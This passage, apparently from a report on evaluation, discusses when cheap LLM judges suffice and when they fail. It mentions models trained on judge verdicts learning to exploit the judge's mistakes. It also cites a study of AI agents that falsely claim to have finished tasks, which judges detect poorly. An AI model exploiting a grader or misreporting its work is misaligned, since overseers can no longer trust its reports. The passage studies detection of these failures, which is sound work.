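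In a rough comparison of many systems, a single wrong verdict hardly matters as long as the order stays about right. A weak judge can therefore narrow a long list before a stronger one grades the finalists. The shortlist should be generous. In LALA, Qwen ranked Gemma 4 31B ninth while people ranked it fourth, so a shortlist of five would have excluded it. Regrading nine finalists with GPT-6 Astra would cost about $770, roughly half the price of grading all 17. A weak judge is also good enough for matching short answers to a reliable reference, because a stronger one would correct few of its verdicts.

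A cheaper judge is riskier for choosing between two leading systems, because a small bias can reverse the result and the wrong choice may affect thousands of users. Training a model on the judge's verdicts is riskier still, because the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The money saved on the judge is likely to be small compared with the cost of a failed training run.

Some tasks are unsuitable even for a fairly strong judge. MagicSchool could not make five of its checks precise enough to use. All five tested whether a response had followed long and varied instructions, and even the best versions flagged between 2% and 21% of the test cases. The team now thinks a separate check for each important instruction would work better.

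Judges also do badly when the evidence is outside the text they read. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied AI agents that say they have finished a task when they haven't. On one benchmark, five judges with various instructions scored no higher than 0.65 AUC at recognising these cases (0.5 is chance). A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83. For the same amount of human review, such classifiers found four to eight times as many false claims as the best judge.

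For higher-stakes uses, the study recommends checking directly whether the agent did the work. Grynets and colleagues did this for part of their database test. They compared 216 converted pieces of code with a real Oracle database and could show that 108 were correct.
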